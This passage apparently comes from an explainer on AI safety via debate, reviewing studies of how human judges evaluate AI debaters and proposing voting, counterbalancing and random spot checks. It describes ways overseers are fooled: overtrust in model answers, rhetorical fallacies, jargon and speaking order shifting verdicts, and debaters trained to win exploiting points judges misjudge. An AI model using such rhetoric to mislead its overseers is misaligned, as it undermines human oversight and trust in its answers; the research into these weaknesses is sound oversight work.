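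The judges in these debate studies weren't experts on the stories, but they were probably better at weighing arguments than typical online workers. Most of Michael and colleagues' judges were on a university debating team. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their judgements best.

How well debate appears to work also depends on what it is compared with. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a useful stand-in for a deceptive system, but always trusting that adviser is a poor strategy, which makes it easier for debate to beat. When a model is right three-quarters of the time, debate has to do better than simply trusting the model, and Recchia and colleagues' version did not.

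### Biases of judges

People may trust a model too readily even when they can check its answers. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers and then researched them online. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people working with an assistant did better than either the assistant or people alone. On exam questions, people who got the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the assistant, and those who hadn't questioned it at all did best. This suggests that many participants answered what they knew and trusted the assistant on everything else. That works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't help them catch the model's mistakes.

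In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway a debate. They had 369 people each judge one debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or an early point meant to influence how the judge saw everything after it.

The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar effects, but the data were too limited to confirm any of them separately. Judges who could say which side was using such techniques chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges.

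Some features of the experiment probably exaggerate the effect. The researchers kept only debates in which the rhetoric had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had pushed none of them toward the other side. They also left the speeches of the opponent unchanged, who therefore could not expose a fallacy or object to the jargon. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to rhetoric but not how much a good opponent could protect them.

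Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so the two in which the truth came first may have been easier. Overall, judges were right roughly half the time, no better than chance. The false suspects were those whom readers of the original stories had most often suspected. The study did not include a comparison group that judged without a debate.

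### A debate with many judges

A debate can reduce a question to one small, contested point with the relevant evidence attached, which suits non-expert workers. Irving and colleagues suggest asking several randomly chosen judges and taking a majority vote. If each judge is right 84% of the time, as in Michael and colleagues' debates, the majority of five independent judges would be right 97% of the time. This requires five judgements, compared with 97,655 if five people each checked every step of the example tree. The organiser could spend some of the savings on better training and screening.

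Voting helps only with some mistakes, though. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, which another judge might have caught. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so more judges would have had no better information. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came after only one round, and an organiser could require at least two.

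A vote can also magnify a bias that the judges share. Suppose each judge has a 55% chance of being right, and clever rhetoric on the wrong side lowers this by 8.6 points to 46.4%. The chance that a majority of 101 independent judges is right then falls from 84% to 23%. An organiser can at least reduce the effect of speaking order by showing each order to half the judges, as Khan and colleagues did with their AI judges.

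Another way to divide a debate is to give each judge only part of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. In theory such judges can still be effective, but they may miss that a debater has changed position since statement 12. In the food-waste debate, workers who see only the last point could check whether the fuel price includes tax, but if the debater had quietly switched to another estimate, they couldn't tell whether the answer still mattered. Before sending out the final point, the organiser could have both debaters agree in writing on what each possible answer would imply.

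The debaters also choose the final points of a debate, so these points are not typical units. Systems trained to win will learn which points people tend to misjudge. The organiser could find where judges go wrong by mixing in debates with known answers, as long as those debates are as difficult as the rest.

The official could combine debate with ordinary checking by holding debates on the climate report's 20 most important findings, sending each final point to five people, and spending the rest of the budget on checks of randomly chosen pages. The random checks guard against mistakes that the debaters share. If both debaters are copies of the same model, and neither knows that the carbon price in chapter 4 is out of date, neither will bring it up in a debate. A worker who compares that page with a current source might notice.
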